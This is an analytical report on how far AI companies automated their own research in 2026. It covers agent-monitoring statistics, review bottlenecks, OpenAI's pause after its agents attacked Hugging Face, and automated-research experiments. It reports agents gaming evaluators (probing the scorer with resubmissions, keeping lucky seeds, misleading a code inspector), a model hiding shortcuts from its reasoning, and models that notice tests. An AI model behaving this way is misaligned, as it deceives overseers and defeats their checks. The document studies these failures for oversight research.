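OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), updated these measurements. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

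The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. For example, suppose agents always complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 26 to 72 percent of the total, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

The average also combines jobs with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

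In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people and models carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

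By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work ran entirely without people. Because Claude models both did the research and rated it, a shared error about what supervision involves could affect the whole index.

Anthropic also reported on how it watches its agents:

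- Software checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000, out of more than a billion agent decisions.
- Other software examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these, those with the highest priority, go to people.

People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and software selects which ones. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses a lot. Having people check a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help distinguish the two.

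### Google's finding and METR's outside assessment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found that the company's AI research and development as a whole had not accelerated significantly, although Google was automating some parts. People were still involved in the work.

This is consistent with Anthropic's 80 percent figure. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research overall if the work people still do limits the pace.

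AI may have contributed even if progress did not accelerate. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

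METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, according to Globaia, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at Anthropic could explain more of the acceleration than METR thought.

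Anthropic could also remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. Although the examiners were independent, readers can't check much of their reasoning.

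Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning that automated research was becoming dangerous. In its independent *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but disagrees about the threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

In a review in May, METR (2026) had also concluded that a staff survey in an earlier risk report provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. The same difficulty affects a March poll in which Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

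### Amdahl's law and the pressure on review

As Claude writes more code, human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If the slow part originally takes a share *s* of the time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

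Suppose review takes 8 hours of a 40-hour project, or 20 percent (an invented figure). If AI does the other 32 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 3.2 hours. The whole project then takes 11.2 hours including review, which is about 3.6 times faster.

| Speed of everything except review | Speed of the whole project | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 20% |
| 2× | 1.7× | 33% |
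| 10× | 3.6× | 71% |
| 100× | 4.8× | 96% |
| Instant | 5× | 100% |

Review takes as long as before, but it now accounts for most of the delay. Halving review time would originally have saved 4 hours out of 40, but now it would save 4 hours out of 11.2 and raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to about 5.6 times. Making all the other work another ten times faster would help less. A manager who wants faster progress therefore has a strong reason to cut review, and that reason gets stronger as the models become more capable.

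Managers can hire more reviewers, give them better tools, hand part of the review to another model, or let people skim. Skimming is the easiest choice at first, because the time saved is visible the same day and a missed bug may not cause trouble for months. The arithmetic assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of review and that no other work goes on during the review. Agents can start the next project while a person reviews the last one, but then more work piles up for the reviewer.

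The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase output only up to a limit. For example, if each line needs a fixed amount of thinking and checking, and this takes half an engineer's time, even instant coding would only double output. For an eightfold increase, the other work could take no more than an eighth of the time. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. But if the other work did take more than an eighth of the time, either AI has also sped up the thinking and checking or each line now gets less of it.

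Researchers also disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if staff worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times faster, and guesses that about 5 times faster would be enough.

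If Amdahl's law described the whole process, the lower figure would imply that faster staff could not speed up 37.5 percent of it, and the higher figure that they could not speed up about 49 percent. A fairly small disagreement about the slow share therefore produces an eightfold disagreement about how much AI must help. Neither company surveys nor counts of merged code measure the slow share.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped

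In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to call a halt after its agents, according to Fortune (2026) and OpenAI, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs the software environments used in training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. Other research continued. Astra-class models, the company's most capable, still ran some experiments, but most of the computing power for these went to testing the new safety and security measures.

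On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction.

These percentages imply that the other models already had nearly three times as much computing power as Astra. If Astra started with 100 units, the others had about 293. Astra then lost about 59 and the others gained about 50, so the total fell only from 393 to about 384, or a little over 2 percent.

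OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to models the restrictions did not cover, and some researchers reported doing so. The data cover only reinforcement learning and don't show how useful the substitute work was. Researchers might have learned less from weaker models, or might have developed methods they could later apply to Astra.

The episode is good evidence that people at a leading company could still halt an important part of the loop for two weeks, but much weaker evidence that they could slow the loop as a whole. Being able to move computing power elsewhere makes a restriction less disruptive, and so easier for managers to accept, but it also means the restriction slows the loop less. The episode also doesn't show whether anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped it, since the company decided what to pause and when to resume.

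Anthropic argues that a wider pause would need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company acting alone could stop immediately, but that might only give a competitor the lead.

### Measuring oversight

Most of the companies' figures measure how much AI does rather than how well people oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to fill such gaps. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

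The number of changes that need careful review but don't get it can grow even as oversight improves. Suppose agents produce 1,000 such changes a week and engineers review 800, leaving 200 unreviewed. If the agents then produce 2,000 and better tools let the engineers review 1,400, the number left unreviewed triples to 600, although the engineers review 75 percent more than before.

Six of the measures bear most directly on the checkpoints:

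| Measure | What a company would record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the oversight system | How often it catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether an AI would try without being told |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI influenced choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate its role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output and on other activities | Doesn't show how carefully they reviewed |
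| Defects in AI output | Faults, when people found them, and what review the work had received | Some faults go unnoticed |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | An AI may avoid detection |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Approval can become a formality |

The record of defects would come closest to measuring what review achieves. Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer was a step in this direction, but it used old incidents and did not compare different kinds of review. Even a good record could be misleading, because engineers presumably look hardest at the riskiest changes, so carefully reviewed code might have more faults than skimmed code. A company could avoid this by choosing changes at random for extra review.

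Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, they would be concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its output contained more defects. A fall in recorded subversion would be reassuring only if tests showed that the oversight system was still good at catching subversion.

Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys about productivity easy to run and not very sensitive. Data on defects and subversion are moderately to highly sensitive, because they could embarrass a company or reveal its weaknesses, and data on high-stakes decisions are highly sensitive. Companies therefore have the least reason to publish the figures from which outsiders could learn the most about oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

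## Experiments in which AI runs the research loop

At AI companies, people still choose most research questions and decide which results to trust. In 2026 several groups ran smaller experiments in which AI agents did nearly all the work between those two steps. These experiments needed an evaluator, the test, program or model that scores the results. Agents often found ways to raise the score without doing better work, which is called evaluator gaming or reward hacking. Soviet factories gamed their targets in tonnes and roubles in much the same way.

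### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how a weak model can train a stronger one to outperform its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

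The teacher had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the student had four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

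People chose the problem, the models, the data and the scoring metric. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as weighting some training examples more than others. The agents then invented methods, ran experiments and posted their findings on a shared forum. They did not have the correct answers, so they sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned the score.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

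In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), giving the agents vague directions helped a lot. Agents without them soon settled on a few similar ideas, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Detailed instructions made the agents do worse. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing rushed into full experiments, whereas those without one tried a small test first.

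The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, recovering 94 percent of the gap in checking mathematics and 47 percent in checking computer code. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at checking code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 78 percent of the gap rather than 97 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the large model poorly, because they asked it only for a one-letter answer. Nobody has shown that the agents' ideas succeed at scale, though a single trial of a weaker method doesn't show that they fail.

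### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game, and none of them predicted what the agents would do:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting numbers, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation.
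- Agents changed one prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

The last trick works because each question had only two possible answers. On a test with 1,000 questions, changing one prediction raises accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point if the new answer is right and lowers it by the same amount if it is wrong. An agent could learn every answer with 1,001 submissions. The agents used the trick only on the five questions they were least sure about.

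Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents just planned their submissions more carefully.

Choosing lucky copies is harder to distinguish from honest research, because researchers also repeat experiments and keep good results. If the scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 10 copies will score about 0.03 above the average and the best of 100 about 0.05, even though the method is no better.

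Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected, but it may have missed others. The agents could also tune their methods to the chat test because they could submit as often as they liked, so the 97 percent result may somewhat overstate how well the best method works. The transfer to mathematics is better evidence that the method really works, since the researchers kept its design and adjusted only its settings.

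### Hidden tests and code inspectors

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a much stricter evaluator in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults in AI models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced it. Each method could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

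The agents never saw the test questions. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, which it could not change once it knew the result. A separate copy of Claude inspected the code for forbidden data, and another check compared the code with the paper. The researchers also kept back one benchmark for each fault and never told the agents it existed.

The score was the geometric mean of a method's improvements on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third, the geometric mean is 32 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 55 percent. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent gains little by gaming a single benchmark. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

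The agents' best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap. For each fault, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks.

The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

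Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference. This seems to conflict with the April result, but the August agents had already read a shared survey of earlier research. Removing the survey cut their progress on sycophancy from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. People may still have guided the search through their published papers.

After the experiments, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In 10, it had created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the inspector. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission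 of a method that already worked.

These figures are a minimum because the same model invented the methods, inspected the code and confirmed the cheating, so every copy could miss the same trick. The hidden benchmarks are a better safeguard because they don't depend on Claude recognising a trick.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to AI building its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8. The comparison covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 optimised its data for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures.

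### A penalty that hid the evidence

The monitor could recognise cheating partly because the agents wrote about it in their reasoning. One described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Another planned how to describe its training data so that the inspector would not notice that it resembled a benchmark.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, during a training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

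A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards, yet it would have shown a large improvement. The penalty made some errors invisible to such a monitor, and Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. People designed this training run, but an automated loop could make the same mistake if it selected models with few recorded violations.

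### Recursive and AIDE²

Other groups have built systems that improve AI software over many rounds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. People set the objective, and the system then proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment, checked the result and chose what to try next.

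BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts to game all three benchmarks, especially the one for GPU kernels. Some programs stored an answer and reused it instead of repeating the calculation, and others exploited the way the benchmark measured time. Recursive responded with increasingly strict automatic checks, which it developed with help from people and AI. Stricter checks remove known tricks, but the next version of the system is still left searching for any that the checks miss.

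Even an honestly achieved record on such a benchmark may have limited use. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked on another small-model speed test. The company is not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would work for training real models.

In September, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, presented AIDE², which improves a research agent's own code. The code tells a language model how to search for solutions, what to remember and which solution to submit. AIDE² leaves the model itself unchanged and works as follows:

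1. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version.
2. The new version works on a set of AI research tasks, with a fixed budget in dollars for each. It can see a public score as it works.
3. It submits one solution to each task, and the system scores these solutions on data that the new version has not seen.
4. The average of the hidden scores is its grade. If this is the highest grade so far, the next round starts from the new version.

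In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. People at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the human-developed agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

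The fixed budget matters because an agent can often get a better result by spending more. Under AIDE²'s rules, the agent had to get better results with the same money. One successful rewrite replaced the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which made room for more attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for gaming separately. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, and the researchers timed each kernel first on its own and then inside programs that train AI models, to see how much of the gain survived. The gaming rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 test cases) for the original agent to 32 percent (12 of 38) for the final one, compared with 39 percent for Weco's human-designed agent. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for honesty, but it comes from one line of agents, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites caused it.

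A plausible cause of the fall in gaming is the final agent's instruction to favour solutions that would work on hidden data. The agent also had a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but the rule never changed which solution it chose. Someone who read the code might have credited this rule with the fall.

In one rewrite, the new agent patched part of the evaluator, a scoring program that crashed on every test whenever a single test failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent could affect how the system graded its work, so this part of the evaluator was not a true outside reference.

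AIDE² also falls short of full recursive self-improvement. Weco's human-designed agent wrote all 99 proposals in the main run, so the research agent improved while the agent improving it stayed the same. The researchers later had an improved research agent do the rewriting, and compared it with the human-designed agent over three runs each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent was roughly as good at improving agents as the human-designed one, but Good's intelligence explosion would need it to be better, and these runs don't show that.

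### The Gödel machines

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an older and stricter kind of self-rewriting program, a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are generally impractical, so later systems test their changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects an agent from the archive, has it edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It adds working versions to the archive, and later rounds can start from any agent there. The programming problems and parts of the search procedure remain fixed.

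The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, introduced in June, lets the evaluators change as well. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors are adapting too. It can, for example, improve an agent that writes scientific papers alongside another that reviews them:

1. Start an archive with a workspace that contains a writer, a reviewer and an agent that can edit the code of both.
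2. Choose a reviewer and keep it unchanged for a period called an epoch.
3. During the epoch, either create an edited copy of a workspace or test an existing one. The fixed reviewer judges the writers' papers. New reviewers judge papers for which the right decision is already on record.
4. At the end of the epoch, compare the new reviewers with the current one on a fixed set of such papers. Replace the current reviewer only if a new one scores higher.
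5. If the reviewer changes, delete the writers' results that depended on the old one and start the next epoch.

Step 5 is necessary because a pass from a lenient reviewer doesn't mean the same as a pass from a strict one. Without it, writers that did well under the old reviewer would keep an unfair lead.

The comparison in step 4 uses a score deliberately set low enough that an agent's true success rate is probably higher. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 tests scores about 0.64, while one that succeeds in 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The second agent scores higher because it has been tested more. This makes it harder for a new agent to take over after a few lucky results.

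Adding an evolving code reviewer raised the success rate on a set of programming problems from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. The programs still had to pass fixed tests, so this is fairly strong evidence that a second kind of evaluator can help a search.

Paper writing had no fixed test of the finished product, so Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers from the best Red Queen writer and from a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer. The search that produced the best Red Queen writer cost about five times as much as the fixed-reviewer search, but another Red Queen writer, from a search that cost about as much as the fixed-reviewer one, did nearly as well.

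| AI reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-reviewer system | Accepted from the Red Queen system |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier reviewer that did not evolve | 1% | 5% |
| A reviewer from an older self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| The fixed-reviewer system's own evolved reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| The Red Queen system's reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

All four AI reviewers preferred the Red Queen papers, which suggests that the writer had not merely learned to please one of them. But the reviewers' acceptance rates ranged from 5 to 86 percent, and no human reviewed the papers, so the test is weak evidence of the papers' quality.

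### What anchors an evolving evaluator

The Red Queen system's reviewers depend on decisions that people made about earlier papers. This fixed set works like the master gauges at an armory, because a new reviewer has to agree with it before anyone uses the reviewer to judge other work. Iacob and colleagues express the protection mathematically. If *Q* is a reviewer's true score on the fixed set and η (eta) is the largest possible error in estimating it, then

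Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If each estimate can be wrong by up to one percentage point, a replacement can be at most two points worse than the reviewer it replaced. The evaluator could therefore drift, in theory losing 20 points over ten unlucky replacements. Testing every candidate on the whole set would remove this estimation error.

But the reviewer could keep a perfect score on the fixed set and still judge new papers badly, because the writers are learning to produce whatever it accepts, and their papers may have faults that those in the set lacked. In the system with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

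To correct this, Iacob and colleagues took AI-written papers that an earlier, since-replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80 percent of the recorded human decisions. But the method counts every accepted AI paper as a mistake, even if some deserved to pass. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI and human papers are equally good, and establishing that would require independent human judgement.

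The human decisions also have faults. If conference reviewers regularly overlook a certain kind of error, an AI reviewer can learn to overlook it too and score higher for doing so. Anchoring the AI reviewer to human decisions stops it from drifting away from the human reviewers' judgments, but it can't correct their mistakes.

### Models that learn from their own output

Research on "model collapse" looked at a simpler loop, in which each model is trained on text or images that the previous one generated. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the loss of rare material in such loops among the field's documented results.

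Rare material is lost first because a random sample can miss it by chance. If one example in 1,000 describes a rare disease, a set of 1,000 generated examples has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model trained only on a set with none would have no information about the disease, and neither would later models trained on its output.

Fresh data can prevent this decline. In a simple model of the process, each generation fits a bell curve to *n* examples and generates the next set from it. If *v* is the share of the original variation that remains and *f* is the share of examples that come from the outside world, then on average, ignoring small shifts in the curve's centre,

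v(next) = (1 − 1/n)(f + (1 − f)v)

| Outside examples in each generation | Variation left in the long run (n = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

With no outside data, 37 percent of the variation is left after 100 generations, and it keeps shrinking. If one example in 100 comes from outside, the decline stops at about half the original variation. Reusing the original data in every generation would also stop the decline, but any gaps in those data would remain. Halsey's advice to go back to scraping from time to time works the same way, by bringing in accuracy from outside the line of machines.

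Real language models are far more complicated than a bell curve, and developers rarely feed all of a model's output back into training without selection. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, 74 percent of the agents' methods used text generated by the model being trained, and many of these methods improved its behavior. They selected or labelled the text by rules, and methods were kept based on their results on separate benchmarks, so the outside information came from the selection rather than from fresh text. This worked over a short period of training, but it doesn't show that a model could learn from its own output for many generations.

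### Questions without a score

The agents did almost everything between the question and the score, but people still supplied the question and the standard behind the score. How much of these loops runs without people therefore depends on whether those two contributions count as part of the loop.

| Experiment | Who chose the problem | Who designed the methods | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
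| Wen and colleagues | People | Agents | Correct answers on a separate server |
| Chen and colleagues | People | Agents | Fixed benchmarks, some of them hidden |
| Recursive | People | Agents | Benchmarks with checks that became stricter |
| AIDE² | People | Agents | Hidden data for a fixed set of tasks |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | People | Agents | Tests, or AI evaluators checked against human decisions |

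Much research has no such score. An answer can be correct but unimportant, and an experiment can run perfectly without settling the question. Some developers have used AI reviewers to judge this kind of work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers, and an Automated Reviewer that evaluates them. The researchers compared the reviewer's decisions with those of a real conference. It rated papers from recent models as close to the standard of a conference workshop, which is usually easier to get into than the main conference.

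Other developers have sent AI-written papers to human reviewers without saying who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why an acceptance is weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

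In August, Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were still unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results.

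| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The researchers rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach again. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

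The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them. The result may not hold for more capable models released since, including GPT-6 Astra, which the Red Queen experiment used.

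The agents had instructions to get AI reviews of their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers and continuing with the same research.

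## What the checkpoints did, and which ones an automated AI research loop would lose

In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers could criticise the agents' papers but not reject them. Most of the eight cases likewise kept some of the six checkpoint jobs but weakened others.

| Job | Case that shows it best | What followed when it weakened | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | American toolmakers, whose customers influenced the designs | Springfield Armory, with no outside buyer, could not say how accurate its rifle parts had to be | A private gauge maker, hired in wartime |
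| Outside reference | British workshops | Where makers copied without checking, errors could build up | Standard plates and, much later, laser light |
| Outside reference | Experiments run by AI agents | Agents worked out answers from their scores | Tests the agents never saw |
| Independent eyes | Compilers | A hidden fault could pass to every successor | A second compiler of different origin |
| Refusal | Soviet factories | Factory inspectors passed bad work on the director's orders | State inspectors, until the government needed the output |
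| Stopping | Robot factories | Automatic retries could hide a worsening fault | Alarms, and engineers who study the causes |
| Stopping | AI companies | Researchers moved work to models that OpenAI's restrictions did not cover | Nothing yet: managers still decide |
| Carrying skill | Numerical control | New, low-paid operators let scrap pile up | Experienced operators who could correct the programs |

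Instruments and programs took over the checking where somebody could define the error in advance, such as a broken thread or a compiler that didn't match its source code. Elsewhere, another person usually did. Eight cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and scandals leave better records than factories where a machine took over an inspector's job and nothing went wrong.

### What people cost the loops

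Keeping people in the loop causes delay. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Reviewing each fix for half an hour would have taken one person ten 40-hour weeks, which is far less than four years but longer than the month in which Claude made the fixes.

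People also miss faults, as Intel's engineers did with the Pentium, and sometimes they have reasons not to look. FANUC's engineers steered a noise test towards a pass for two decades. People can hold a field back too. Halsey blamed half a century of stagnation on British engineers' respect for Whitworth.

Experts can back the wrong ideas too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates, and Google's AI system Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are far too few to rank people against machines, and Google chose the example. Still, an automated loop only has to do better than real people, who sometimes defer to an authority such as Whitworth.

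### Where a test can decide

Mathematics has the most reliable outside reference. A person or model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, which it could still do without people. But Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure the statement matches the original problem, just as someone still has to read a compiler's source code after Wheeler's test shows that the compiler matches it.

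Measured speed is nearly as reliable a reference, provided the agents can't access the timer. Most laboratory science also has a good reference, but using it is slow. A model can propose a catalyst in minutes, but somebody still has to make and measure it. Google DeepMind expects automated laboratories to help in some fields, though cells will still take time to grow.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the top score. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers, but the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, so each answer counted for more than 6 percent of the total. A loop that improves quickly needs a steady supply of harder tests, and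 if the models write those too, the loop no longer has an outside reference to be checked against.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a 2026 research agenda, distinguishes work with a defined goal from work with only a general direction. A researcher following a hunch has no signal to show when the work has gone off course, and even a good approach may set the work back for a while. Mistakes also spread to later experiments. If each experiment leads to three more, one wrong result can undermine 39 later experiments within three rounds (3 + 9 + 27).

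Whether a model has sound aims is mostly a question of this second kind. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A coding test has a right answer, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model would deceive people or seek power given the chance.

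Models may also recognise a test. In about 1 percent of test transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be under evaluation. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of this awareness in 29 percent. Suppressing those signs made the model behave somewhat worse. The tests may therefore have been unrepresentative, as FANUC's specially fitted test machines were.

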